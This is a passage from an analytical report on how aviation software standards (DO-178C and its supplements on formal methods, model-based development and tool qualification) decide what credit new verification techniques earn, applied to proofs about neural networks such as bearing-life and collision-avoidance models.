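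Joyce illustrates this with a system that switches electrical power on and off in response to three inputs, x, y and z. Input x turns the power on and z turns it off. An engineer wants to leave out y to keep the model small. Joyce's first simplified model implies that after z the power stays off until the next x. This is false, presumably because y can also turn the power on. An engineer who relied on the model might conclude that a circuit was safe to touch when it was not. A conservative model can also omit y, but it has to allow for the power coming on without x. The engineer can prove less with this model, but everything proved with it is true of the real system.

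This check depends on human judgement. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult when the informal requirement and its formal version are far apart. Joyce adds that it was not entirely clear what would count as an acceptable demonstration. A mistake in the check would undermine the proof however good the tool was, so a committee should probably give the check as much attention as it gives the mathematics.

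### Showing that the proof still holds after compilation

A proof about source code does not cover errors that the compiler introduces. Developers run tests on the executable code, so tests can reveal these errors.

Compilers also add code that the programmer did not write. In AdaCore's example, an Ada statement that copies part of one array into another typically becomes a loop in the executable code. At level A, DO-178C already requires developers to find and verify such additions. AdaCore explains that this is not enough to support a proof, because the developer also has to consider the compiled code that does correspond to the source.

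DO-333 deals with the problem through an objective called property preservation. Brown and colleagues compare this with the accepted practice of measuring test coverage on source code and using the result to judge tests of the executable code. Both depend on a reliable link between the source code and the executable code.

DO-333 does not prescribe how to establish the link, and AdaCore still calls it an "open topic". One approach is to qualify the compiler, but Moy and Ledinot report that companies rarely do this because it takes so much work. Another is to examine the compiler's output, as Airbus did for its early proofs.

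Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, proposes running the integration tests twice. In SPARK, the conditions that an engineer has proved can also run as checks inside the program, and the developer switches these checks on for the first run. In the elevator example, the program would confirm after each call that the angle was within 20 degrees. A serious compiler error would very probably make some check fail. The developer then repeats the tests with the checks switched off and compares the outputs, to make sure that the checks have not affected the rest of the compiled code.

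Moy works for AdaCore, which sells SPARK. His method uses a limited number of tests to support a claim about all inputs. AdaCore replies that these tests confirm the formal analysis rather than replace it. That seems reasonable for a well-established compiler, but the tests are weaker evidence than the proof they support.

The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, have proved mathematically that it preserves the meaning of the source code. CompCert is therefore a counterexample, at least for C, to Moy's argument that no reasonable approach can give enough confidence that a compiler is correct in all possible cases. Brahmi and colleagues reported in 2018 that Airbus was introducing CompCert on operational projects. They expected it to let Airbus use source code analysis for objectives that traditionally required testing or analysis of machine code. Because DO-333 states the objective and leaves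 the technique open, Airbus could propose CompCert without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

### Four checks in place of code coverage

Test coverage, the usual measure of how much code the tests have run, is meaningless for a proof. The proof about the elevator function has zero test coverage, even though it covers every possible input.

The subgroup dealt with this by asking what the measure was for. Brown and colleagues list its purposes from DO-178B, which are to find gaps in the tests, inadequate requirements, and dead or deactivated code. Dead code is included by mistake and can never run, while deactivated code is included on purpose but not used in this version of the product. DO-333 replaces the measure with four checks that serve the same purposes.

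| Check | What the developer must show | In the elevator example |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage of each requirement | The proof covers all cases, and its assumptions hold | Both inputs really do stay between −1,000 and 1,000 |
| Complete set of requirements | Every input condition has a specified output, and every output has specified input conditions | The 20-degree limit fails by itself, because it does not determine which angle to return |
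| No unintended data flow | Outputs depend only on the inputs that the requirements allow | The function does not also read the flap setting |
| Dead or deactivated code | The developer has identified any such code and dealt with it | There is no leftover branch for an older autopilot |

Airbus divided the completeness check between a tool and its engineers, but Moy and Ledinot point out that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement. Suppose the engineer rewrites the elevator requirement to give an exact angle for every pair of inputs. The requirement then passes the check but still does not cover high speed, because airspeed is not one of the inputs.

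Brown and colleagues write that a developer who cannot show that the requirements are complete has to go back to measuring code coverage, which means running tests. This fallback is sensible because it prevents developers from proving a few easy properties to avoid testing everything else.

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, requires the search for dead code to include human review or some other analysis that is not formal. Moy and Ledinot explain that no program can identify all unreachable code without also raising false alarms, and a tool with few enough false alarms to be practical will miss some of it. Such a tool is unsound for this purpose, so it fails DO-333's soundness condition.

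In 2011 Joyce was unsure whether these checks would be practical. Developers did not commonly use formal methods to look for unintended functions, and he warned that without a workable substitute for coverage they might have to do almost as much testing as before. Two years later, Moy and Ledinot described how Airbus and Dassault met the checks. Both companies did part of the work manually. At Dassault, for example, colleagues reviewed the list of properties for completeness, which was manageable because most properties were simple. To rule out unintended data flow, Dassault relied on a qualified tool that generated the code from a model.

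The subgroup also considered whether developers could combine partial results from proofs and tests, but concluded that it was only practical to establish coverage of any one component by one method or the other. This is presumably because a coverage tool reports which lines the tests have run, while a proof leaves no comparable record for the other lines. Airbus has since chosen between proof and testing separately for each function. Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues (2019) report in *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* that Airbus proved 98.5% of 3,315 C functions and tested the rest.

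### Judge a method by the kind of error it can make

The soundness condition in DO-333 rules out formal analysis methods that can report a faulty function as correct. That error puts passengers at risk and leaves nobody with a reason to look further. The condition allows any number of false alarms and inconclusive results, which take up the developer's time and may force a return to testing.

The soundness condition suited formal methods because a mathematical argument for soundness could replace years of results. Testing could not meet it, since a faulty program can pass every test. A committee considering another technique that sometimes passes faulty products would therefore need a different threshold, probably based on how many faults the technique misses in trials.

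The way the subgroup replaced code coverage is easier to reuse. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), a paper for industry, explains that the objectives for executable code stay the same when a developer uses formal methods, but the objectives for checking whether the verification was good enough change. No proof could have passed the coverage rule as it was, but dropping the rule without a replacement would have removed developers' main way of noticing missing requirements and unexplained code. The subgroup could find a substitute because DO-178B stated what coverage analysis was supposed to detect.

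### Nobody measured whether proof was as good as testing

According to Joyce, the subgroup expected formal methods to be "at least as good as" the conventional approach. But nobody seems to have measured whether they are, and the published accounts of the Airbus and Dassault pilot projects do not compare the faults that each method found.

Part of the reply is that the old approach offered no measured standard for comparison. According to AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, DO-178C itself states that testing in general cannot show the absence of errors. Accident records would not have helped much either. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since DO-178B appeared in 1992, nobody had attributed any deaths to software that failed to implement its requirements. With a record like that, accident statistics could take decades to reveal even a noticeably worse method.

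A logical reply is more convincing. If a test can show that a function breaks its requirement, a sound analysis cannot prove that the function meets it, as long as the formal statement matches the requirement, the assumptions are true and the compiler preserves the property. For faults that a test can reveal, proof is therefore at least as good as testing, and nobody needs an experiment to establish this.

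But tests sometimes find faults that nobody was looking for. Running software on the target computer can expose a wrong assumption about the hardware, or produce behaviour so strange that an engineer questions the requirement. DO-333 still requires the developer to run some tests, including some on the target computer. These tests and the new checks should catch many such faults, but nobody knows whether they catch as many as the old unit tests did. This gap matters because Brown and colleagues, and Moy and Ledinot, say that errors now tend to come more from the requirements than from the code. Pilots that run both methods could help to fill it if engineers inserted faults into the requirements and the stated assumptions as well as the code.

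## Decide which existing evidence the technique may replace

Once a technique meets the committee's conditions, someone has to decide which existing checks a developer may drop. The regulator may give only partial credit, meaning the new evidence counts but the developer still needs other evidence to satisfy the objective.

A sound proof covers every input, so the argument for giving it full credit is fairly strong. Full credit is harder to justify for simulation, which covers only the cases an engineer chose to run. The DO-178C committee dealt with simulation in DO-331, its supplement on model-based development.

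### What DO-331 counts as a model

Companies were designing flight software as diagrams before any standard covered the practice. In a 2011 draft memorandum, EASA acknowledged that DO-178B did not directly address how to verify the models produced by tools such as SCADE and Simulink.

DO-331 defines a model as an abstract representation of some aspects of a system, used for analysis, verification, simulation or code generation. According to MathWorks (2024), the company that sells Simulink, the supplement distinguishes two types of model. A specification model expresses the high-level requirements, such as what the software must do and how fast, without any internal design. A design model contains the low-level requirements and the architecture, including algorithms and data structures. Any model used to generate source code counts as a design model.

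The elevator function from the previous section would make a small design model. One block adds the pilot's demand to the autopilot's correction, and another limits the result to 200 tenths of a degree in either direction. A code generator can turn this model into C.

Pierre Lionne, who co-chaired the subgroup that wrote DO-331, explains in *DO-178C / ED-12C Model Based Supplement* (Lionne, 2011) that engineers should develop a model from a complete set of requirements outside the model. Otherwise there is nothing to check the model against. In its draft, EASA went further and asked developers to state those requirements in a different form from the model, such as words if the model is a diagram.

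Some companies use one model for both the high-level and the low-level requirements, which removes a stage where someone might have noticed a mistake. Lionne says the developer must then show that the executable code complies with both the model and the requirements above it.

### What simulation and model coverage add

To verify a design model by simulation, an engineer writes simulation cases from the requirements above the model. Each case has inputs and an expected result. For the elevator, one case might have a pilot's demand of 300, a correction of zero, and an expected command of no more than 200. The engineer then runs the model and compares its results with the expected ones.

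MathWorks' *Qualified Model Verification* lists the objectives that simulation can satisfy, including showing that the design complies with the high-level requirements, that it is accurate and consistent, and that its algorithms are accurate. In its 2017 circular, the FAA tells applicants who want credit for simulation to name each objective they plan to satisfy with it, alone or together with reviews and analyses, and to justify in detail how the simulation will satisfy it. Reviews and analyses have to cover everything else.

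Model coverage measures how much of the model the simulation cases exercised. Its main purpose is to find functions that no requirement calls for. Suppose the elevator model contains an extra block that halves the command when the flaps are down. No requirement involves the flaps, so no simulation case lowers them, and the coverage report shows that the block never ran. An engineer can then investigate why it is there.

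Measuring model coverage does not replace measuring code coverage, because the code can contain things that the model does not. TASKING's *DO-331/ED-216 Model-Based Development and Verification Supplement* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing tools, quotes DO-331 to this effect (the supplement's European number is ED-218, not ED-216). The guide adds that authorities may accept model coverage instead in very specific scenarios, case by case.

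### When one model produces both the code and the tests

Software can generate both code and tests from a model. MathWorks' *Qualified Software Testing* describes a tool that generates tests this way when the existing cases do not cover all the low-level requirements. Generating tests from the model saves work but can hide mistakes.

Suppose the engineer who draws the elevator model types 250 into the limiter instead of 200. The code generator produces code with a limit of 250. The test generator works from the same model, so it produces a test in which the demand is 300 and the expected command is 250. The code returns 250, and the test passes. Both coverage reports show 100% because every block in the model and every line of the code has run, but the elevator can move five degrees further than the requirement allows.

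*Methodological Issues in Model-Based Testing* (Pretschner and Philipps, 2005) explains that a test needs some redundancy between what the software should do and what it does. If the code and the tests come from one model, this redundancy is missing and the code is in effect tested against itself. Such tests can still reveal a fault in the code generator or a wrong assumption about the hardware and surrounding software, but not an error in the model.

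DO-331 restores the redundancy by requiring that simulation cases come from the requirements above the model. An engineer who writes a case from "never more than 20 degrees" will catch the wrong limit in the model. The rule would not help if the written requirement were wrong too. It also depends on the engineer working from the requirement rather than copying what the model does, which a regulator may find hard to check.

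### Why the committee kept tests of the executable code

The subgroup argued most over how to treat the executable code. According to Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178C brings modern technology to safety-critical software development* (2012), written by two managers at companies that sell avionics software and tools, some earlier projects had tested software only in the model. Those projects never tested the executable code on the target computer, so in effect they skipped the DO-178 objectives for it.

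The full committee did not accept this as a general rule. It agreed that developers must verify the executable code independently on the target system. In return, it gave credit for many checks of the model's architecture and of the code defined by the model, with simulation cases replacing test cases.

DO-331 also allows simulation, combined with specific analysis, to "partially satisfy" some testing objectives for the executable code, such as compliance with the high-level requirements. TASKING explains that the developer must generate the code from the same design model that was simulated, and plan in advance which requirements to check in the model and which on the target. Developers get no credit for using simulation to show that the code handles abnormal inputs or is compatible with the hardware.

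TASKING lists compliance with the low-level requirements both among the objectives simulation can partly satisfy and among those it cannot. The second listing is more likely to be right for a design model, because the low-level requirements are inside the model, while the simulation cases come from the requirements above it.

When EASA consulted on its draft memorandum, the British defence technology company QinetiQ objected to giving simulation even partial credit on matters of target hardware. It said the draft ruled out simulation for showing compatibility with the target computer, but elsewhere let applicants explain away differences between the simulation and the target. EASA rejected the objection. It replied that the first passage was about verifying the model and the second about verifying the executable code, where the explanation helped to decide how much confidence to place in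 the simulation.

EASA's distinction is useful for other committees. Evidence about a model should count towards objectives about the model. If a developer wants the same evidence to count towards an objective about the finished product, someone has to explain every relevant difference between the model and the product. In the elevator example, these would include the compiler, the processor and the timing of the inputs.

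The compromise may not have ended the older practice at once, because companies could keep using established DO-178B processes. The FAA's 2017 circular allows this for a model-based process only if the agency has already accepted that process on an earlier certified project. A company with approval to test only in the model might therefore have been able to keep doing so.

Military Embedded Systems describes DO-333, the formal methods supplement, as reaching a similar result, with independent verification of the executable code. The objectives did stay in place, but proof can replace many more of the tests than simulation can. According to AdaCore, formal analysis can replace all tests of executable code except those showing that the software is compatible with the target computer.

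The different treatment makes sense. A simulation shares the main weakness of a test, which is that it tries only selected inputs, and it runs the model instead of the real code. Replacing tests with simulation would therefore lose the check on the real code without covering more inputs. A proof does cover more inputs, and DO-333 separately requires the developer to show that the proved property still holds after compilation.

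### Tool qualification depends on what the result replaces

Most new techniques depend on software tools, so a committee also has to decide how much to trust those tools. Under DO-178C, a developer must qualify a tool only when it automates, reduces or eliminates a required step and nobody verifies its output.

DO-178C assigns each tool one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), based on three criteria and the software's assurance level. TQL-1 is the most demanding. A separate document, DO-330, sets out what the developer must do at each level. The table is based on material from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. Its levels match those in the FAA's 2017 circular, which uses them to convert the older DO-178B categories.

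| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool could fail to detect an error, and its result justifies eliminating or reducing another process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could fail to detect an error, and its result replaces only the check that it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

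DO-178B had only two categories of tools, development and verification. *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) explains that the committee split the verification tools according to the credit the developer claims. DO-178C relies on several layers of verification, and a developer who uses a tool's result to drop a different check removes one of those layers.

At TQL-5, the tool's user can do all the work without any data from the tool's developer. The user writes down what the tool has to do, shows that it does this where it will be used, and considers whether any known bugs matter. TQL-4 requires a description of everything the tool does, more detail about its architecture, and evidence that it meets its own requirements. At TQL-1, the work approaches what DO-178C requires for level A flight software.

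Code generators are the main example of criterion 1. Pothon stresses that qualifying a generator shows only that the code matches the model. It does not verify the model, so a qualified generator would have reproduced the wrong elevator limit in the code.

A qualified code generator can still earn credit for all or part of six source-code objectives, although the developer must analyse running time and stack use after generating the code. DO-330 also includes a scenario in which the developer tests code from a representative set of models once, during tool qualification, instead of testing every software version against the low-level requirements. The developer must show that the two approaches are equivalent. This text is supporting information rather than formal guidance, and Pothon reports that the committee approved it only after a long and difficult discussion.

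### One analyser used in two ways

Consider a tool that searches source code for arithmetic overflow. A developer runs it on the whole level A program that contains the elevator function, and it reports that the sum of the two inputs always fits in 32 bits.

Suppose the developer uses this report only to replace an engineer's review of the code for overflows. The credit is limited to an objective about the source code, and all the tests remain. Some of them call the function with very large numbers, so they might still catch an overflow the tool missed. The tool falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. The developer can run it on examples with known overflows and check that it reports them.

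Suppose the developer also wants to drop the tests with very large numbers, arguing that the tool has already ruled out overflow. The tool, the program and the report are the same, but the developer is now using a result about source code to remove tests of the executable code. If the tool is wrong, those tests can no longer catch the mistake. Criterion 2 therefore applies, and the tool needs TQL-4. Besides qualifying the tool, the developer must show that the result still holds after compilation.

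If the program were level C, the tool would need only TQL-5 in both cases. The committee evidently thought that losing a layer justified more work on the tool only where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

Pothon says that a developer who cannot get the data for TQL-4 can qualify the tool at TQL-5 and accept the smaller credit or, if the tool is commercial, produce the missing data. The developer can also start at TQL-5 and keep records while the tool is in use. If some of the other checks never find anything during that time, the developer can propose dropping them and use the records to support a claim for TQL-4.

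This last approach lets trust grow with experience, but the records can be misleading. The other checks may have found nothing because the software had no faults of that type, and then nobody has learned how often the tool misses such faults. The records would be far more convincing if engineers had also inserted faults and the tool had found them.

### A ladder of credit

A committee can turn these rules into four levels. Each level lets the developer drop more of the existing evidence than the one before, so it should also require more from the technique.

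| Rung | What the developer may drop | Example from aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting information | Nothing | Model coverage reports that a company uses to improve its tests |
| Addition to existing evidence | At most, part of an existing check | Simulation that partly satisfies an objective for executable code |
| Replacement for one objective | The old check for that objective | A qualified tool that checks source code against the coding standard |
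| Replacement for several objectives | Several checks, possibly of a different item from the one analysed | Airbus's proofs in place of unit tests |

To reach the lowest rung, a developer should only have to describe what it did and report all the results, including unfavourable ones. In MathWorks' *Airbus Helicopters Accelerates Development of DO-178B Certified Software with Model-Based Design*, for example, engineers working on the EC130 helicopter measured model coverage and used the results to build a complete set of tests for the executable code. They submitted the tests for credit but not the coverage reports. The tests would have had to meet the usual requirements even if the measurements had been poor.

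Before evidence counts as an addition, the developer should name the objective and explain how the evidence bears on it, as the FAA requires for simulation. The expected results must come from a source other than the item under test, or the shared error in the elevator model could go unnoticed. The developer should also list the differences between the test setting and real use. A British military regulation, *Digital Models and Simulations Supporting Airworthiness-Related Decision-Making*, similarly requires models and simulations to come from a credible source and suit their intended use.

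To replace the old check for one objective, the developer should write down which faults that check was supposed to find, then show that the new technique finds them. For a sound analysis, a logical argument can provide most of this evidence. For other techniques, the committee should ask for a trial with inserted faults. A technique that finds all 100 faults in a trial could still miss about 3% of such faults, because a technique with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of finding all 100. To lower the possible miss rate to 1%, the technique would have to find all the faults in a trial of about 300. These calculations apply only to faults like those inserted.

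If a developer wants the technique to replace existing evidence for several objectives, they should justify each replacement separately, since the technique may be good at one objective and useless for another. They should also consider what the old checks caught by accident. A tool should meet a higher standard if its result is used to justify removing a different check, as under criterion 2.

A committee should keep at least one check of the finished product that does not depend on the new technique. Pothon's account of DO-330 describes the independence required when a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one. A single error must not affect both tools, so they may need separate development teams or different technical approaches, and even a shared software library can be a problem. The committee could apply the same test to the check it keeps.

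Techniques should also be able to lose credit, and a committee should decide in advance what sort of failure would reduce it. If a serious fault gets through, the regulator can restore the old check while people investigate, but this is practical only if somebody still knows how to perform it.

### The cost of keeping the old tests

Developers may object that this ladder gives them little reason to adopt a new technique, because on the lower rungs they pay for it and still have to run the old tests. Many will wait for someone else to do the expensive part, and the committee will then never get the evidence it needs to move the technique up a rung.

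The objection has some force, because much of the benefit to Airbus came from dropping unit tests. The DO-178C committee also worried about cost. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) reports that the committee wanted to make its improvements "without raising the bar". For the same reason, the committee tried to keep TQL-5 no more demanding than the old rules for verification tools.

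But a technique can save time without replacing any required test. On the EC130 project, the team tested the code with the cases it had already written for the model, and MathWorks reports that software testing time fell by two-thirds. MathWorks sold the tools and presents the project as a success story, and the result comes from one level C program, so other projects may save less. The project still shows that a developer can benefit from a technique on the lowest rung if the same work also reduces the time spent on existing tests.

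When there is no such saving, the committee can limit how long developers have to use both the old test and the new technique. It should say at the start which results would justify dropping the old test, so that companies can estimate when their investment will pay off. An open-ended promise to review the requirement later is much less useful for budgeting.

The committee could also require the old test for only a random sample of the software. Suppose a developer used a new technique on a program with 3,000 functions, ran the old unit tests on 300 of them chosen at random, and found no fault that the new technique had missed. The developer would avoid about 90% of the unit testing and could be fairly confident that the old tests would find a missed fault in no more than about 1% of the functions, or 30 in the whole program. That might be acceptable at level C or D if other tests remained,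 but at level A the committee should want a stronger argument before letting the developer skip the remaining unit tests.

Sometimes a committee should drop the old check immediately, as happened with code coverage when proofs were accepted. It should keep an old test as a precaution only if it can name a fault that the test could catch and the new technique could miss.

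## Test the conditions on neural network verification

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so a tool can try to prove properties of it, much as Airbus's tools do for C code. This is the AI verification technique closest to the formal methods that aviation admitted in 2011. It is therefore a good first test of the DO-333 conditions, which include soundness, stated assumptions and a substitute for code coverage.

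### What a local robustness proof says

Most proofs about neural networks concern local robustness. An engineer picks one input x₀, usually from the test data, a distance ε, and the largest change δ that the output may make. For a network f, the claim is:

|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ for every input x in which no component differs from x₀ by more than ε.

For an image classifier, the claim is that the assigned class stays the same. ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), lists three possible outcomes: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

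A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show all three. Let its output be f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x), and let x₀ be 0, where the output is 1. Suppose ε and δ are both 1, so the output must stay between 0 and 2 for every input from −1 to 1. The first neuron's value lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 2. This range extends below 0, so the result so far is inconclusive. No input actually produces −1, but the calculation includes it because it treats the neurons as independent when both depend on x.

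The tool can now split the problem at zero. For negative inputs, the second neuron's value is 0, so the output lies between 0 and 1. For positive inputs, the first neuron's value lies between 1 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. Both output ranges are within the limits, which completes the proof. If δ were 0.5, the input −1 would be a counterexample, because its output is 0.

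The leading tools work this way on a much larger scale. They calculate bounds and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, often according to whether a neuron's value is zero or positive. Each split can double the number of cases. A network with 128 neurons has up to 2¹²⁸ cases (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), so a tool may run out of time before reaching an answer.

### A network that predicts bearing wear

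EASA and Collins Aerospace jointly tried the technique on an aviation product. Their April 2023 report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, describes a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that the project checked the network for stability, robustness and monotonicity. Stability concerns small disturbances around the training data, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the conditions the network is meant for. Monotonicity means that the estimate moves in the right direction when the readings change. For example, stronger signs of wear should not lengthen the predicted life.

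Collins also gave three such networks to an annual contest for verification tools, so the details are public. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe tests that change 2 to 16 of a network's 400 to 800 inputs by 5% to 40%. They call this robustness, although it is closer to what Cofer calls stability. A standard would have to settle the vocabulary first. Other tests require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs are within given ranges, and these do not depend on any one test point.

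EASA and Collins proposed formal methods for objectives in EASA's second concept paper that concern stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. They relied on statistical methods for data quality. They did not recommend particular tools and named scalability as the main problem to solve. EASA carried the results into its MLEAP project, whose test cases include drone collision avoidance.

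The bearing networks are no longer difficult to verify. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 cases, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Interest has also spread beyond aircraft. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used the verification tool Marabou to check the local robustness of networks that detect faults on satellites.

### A collision avoidance network that did not turn away

Cofer and two colleagues had earlier used Marabou on a Boeing network that steers an aircraft around other traffic. The network takes eight inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and gives one output, the rate of turn. It has two layers of 64 neurons and learned by trial and error in a simulator. It had already flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft.

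The two aircraft were supposed to stay at least 2,000 metres apart. No general method can decide whether a network will keep them that far apart over a whole flight, so the engineers examined the moment when the distance is exactly 2,000 metres. They checked whether the network could output a turn that brought the aircraft closer when another turn would have prevented it. Marabou found such cases for every angle of approach they tried.

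They also described six encounters in which a pilot would know roughly what to do, and the network could violate those expectations in five. In the sixth, where the other aircraft was close by and flying in the same direction, the network turned away correctly. In a separate check, changing the normalised inputs by 0.02 was enough to switch the command from a strong left turn to a right turn. The engineers attributed the failures to the training, because the simulator had rarely produced these situations.

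This is good evidence that verification can find faults in a network that has already flown, but weaker evidence that a clean result would have justified dropping tests. Marabou accepted only linear constraints, so the engineers had to fix one of the angles in each run. A counterexample found that way is still real, but a proof would have covered only the value chosen for that angle.

Proofs about whole encounters are sometimes possible. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) combined bounds on the network's output with limits on how the aircraft can move, and proved small networks safe. When he relaxed those limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe, so the proof depends on an assumption about how both aircraft fly.

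### How large a network the tools can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 11 teams and 30 sets. The table shows how the winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, did on six of those sets.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
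|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Bearing life (Collins) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

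The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its cases allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, yet more than a third of their cases remained undecided, even though each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its range. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set of problems, had already removed the easiest cases. A standard that admitted networks "up to 138 million parameters" would be meaningless unless it also specified what had to be proved.

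Longer running times help only to a point. In a separate trial, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems, on networks trained to make proofs easier. It left 5% of the problems undecided overall, and 14% for one network. Such training also seems to reduce accuracy when the network must tolerate larger disturbances. One design classified 84% of images correctly when trained for disturbances of 2/255, but 57% when trained for 8/255.

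### Soundness depends on the tool as well as the mathematics

The method in the two-neuron example is sound because the calculated range always includes every output the network can produce. A tool that uses a sound method may still contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the published count combines these two kinds of failure. One tool had 955 such answers, which its developer partly blamed on a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

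Committees cannot always check one tool's results against another's. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs in all 200 cases, while the overall winner reported 123. The α,β-CROWN team had removed most cases with known counterexamples when preparing this set, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably have done as well as ACT. Ladner and colleagues therefore also include problems with known answers or deliberately hidden counterexamples, which serve the same purpose as the inserted faults a committee should want in any trial. The overall winner received one penalty on these problems.

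Some tools do not offer a proof. SobolBox samples many inputs and reports success if it finds no violation, a method its developer calls unsound. Two others sometimes use a statistical method with only a probabilistic guarantee. Under DO-333's rule, none of these results could replace a test, even if the competition's tables list them as "verified".

A committee could avoid much of this trouble by asking for a proof that a second, simpler program can check. The organisers want to require this eventually. Such proofs would matter even more for tools like Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months, mainly with an AI coding assistant, and which came second without a penalty. The usual rules for tool qualification would require someone to justify trust in that code. If an independent checker confirmed each proof, the qualification effort could go mainly into the checker.

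The network in the proof also differs from the one on the aircraft. Many tools assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round their results, and different hardware may round differently. DO-333's requirement that a proved property still hold after compilation applies here too. If the developer can calculate the worst rounding error, one sensible solution is to prove the property with a margin larger than that error.

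### Most of the input space lies between the test points

A local proof covers only the points within ε of a test point. Suppose each input ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05. With five inputs, covering the whole space would take at least 100,000 proofs, which is feasible for a small network. With 400 inputs, as in the smaller bearing networks, it would take at least 10⁴⁰⁰.

Real sensor readings occupy only a small part of that space, so the calculation exaggerates the problem. But usually nobody knows exactly which part, and engineers worry most about unexpected inputs. ISO/IEC also warns that local guarantees do not extend to other samples in the dataset. Cofer treats behaviour between the training points as a separate matter, generalisation, and a stability proof does not settle it.

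The chosen ε may also have little to do with real disturbances. In one set of competition problems, a robot's camera moves slightly while viewing objects indoors. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 cases, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, and a real robot's camera would shake far more.

A test covers only one input, so even a narrow proof is an improvement, which is a good reason to run these tools. It does not justify removing tests of inputs outside the proved regions. The proof also shows only that the answer stays about the same near x₀, so a network that is wrong at x₀ may still pass while being wrong throughout the proved region.

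### Why structural coverage fails and what could replace it

A single test can run all of a neural network's code, because a typical network performs the same additions and multiplications whatever the input. Measuring coverage by which neurons are on or off does not help, because there are far too many combinations to test and an untested combination has no particular meaning. As Cofer explains, neurons, weights and lines of code do not represent design choices that anyone can trace to a requirement. Full coverage therefore cannot reveal unintended behaviour or gaps in the training data.

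DO-333 replaced coverage with several checks, including one that the set of requirements is complete. Neural networks differ greatly in whether they can meet this condition. The original logic for the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems is a large numeric table that specifies an answer for each situation it covers, so engineers can compare a network with the table over the whole range of inputs. Nobody has a similar table for recognising a runway in a photograph, and a local robustness property cannot replace one because it does not define the right answer for a new image.

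### ISO/IEC 24029-2 leaves the pass mark to the user

An international standard for this technique, ISO/IEC 24029-2, already exists. To check stability, the user must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. To check sensitivity, which is how much the output varies, the user must also state the threshold. Anyone comparing two networks must give them the same task, range of inputs and goal.

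These rules make results easier to understand, but the clauses that define the properties do not set a value for ε, a threshold or a pass mark. One company could follow the rules with ε at 0.001 and another with ε at 0.1. The definitions also do not settle how to count undecided cases. For example, one image classifier in the competition's background trials classified 84% of images correctly, but the tool proved it both correct and robust on only 66%. The tool ran out of time on nearly 7%. A committee would have to decide which of these figures mattered.

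General standards probably have to leave such numbers open, since an ε that is safe for a bearing sensor may not be safe for a camera. A standard for one type of product could be stricter and require developers to derive ε from measured sensor noise, let someone outside the development team choose the test points, and count every undecided case as unproved.

### How much credit the technique deserves

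The strongest case is a small network with few inputs, each with a physical meaning and known limits. Engineers can state the requirement over the whole range of inputs, and the tools can often determine whether the network meets it. If an independent checker confirms the proof and the developer accounts for rounding, the proof could replace the tests for that requirement. Cofer would similarly allow simple networks up to level A, with a full assurance process, but does not think complex ones can meet the objectives yet.

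For the bearing networks, proofs around test points deserve credit as an addition to existing evidence on stability, but they should not replace tests of accuracy or generalisation. For networks that interpret images, the results are mostly supporting information for now, and developers should report counterexamples and undecided cases along with the proofs.

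## Limit the first edition to lower-risk uses

A committee can publish a first edition before a technique is ready for every use, restrict it to uses where a mistake would do limited harm, and extend it as evidence accumulates. The committee writing ED-324/ARP6983, the machine learning standard from EUROCAE and the engineering body SAE International, has chosen this approach.

### Seven years of drafting

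The two organisations set up the joint committee in June 2019. Its first job was to establish why the existing standards were inadequate. The committee's terms, on EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page, allowed six months for this, but SAE did not publish the result until April 2021. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* calls the result a gap analysis. The committee needed it before it could write a means of compliance.

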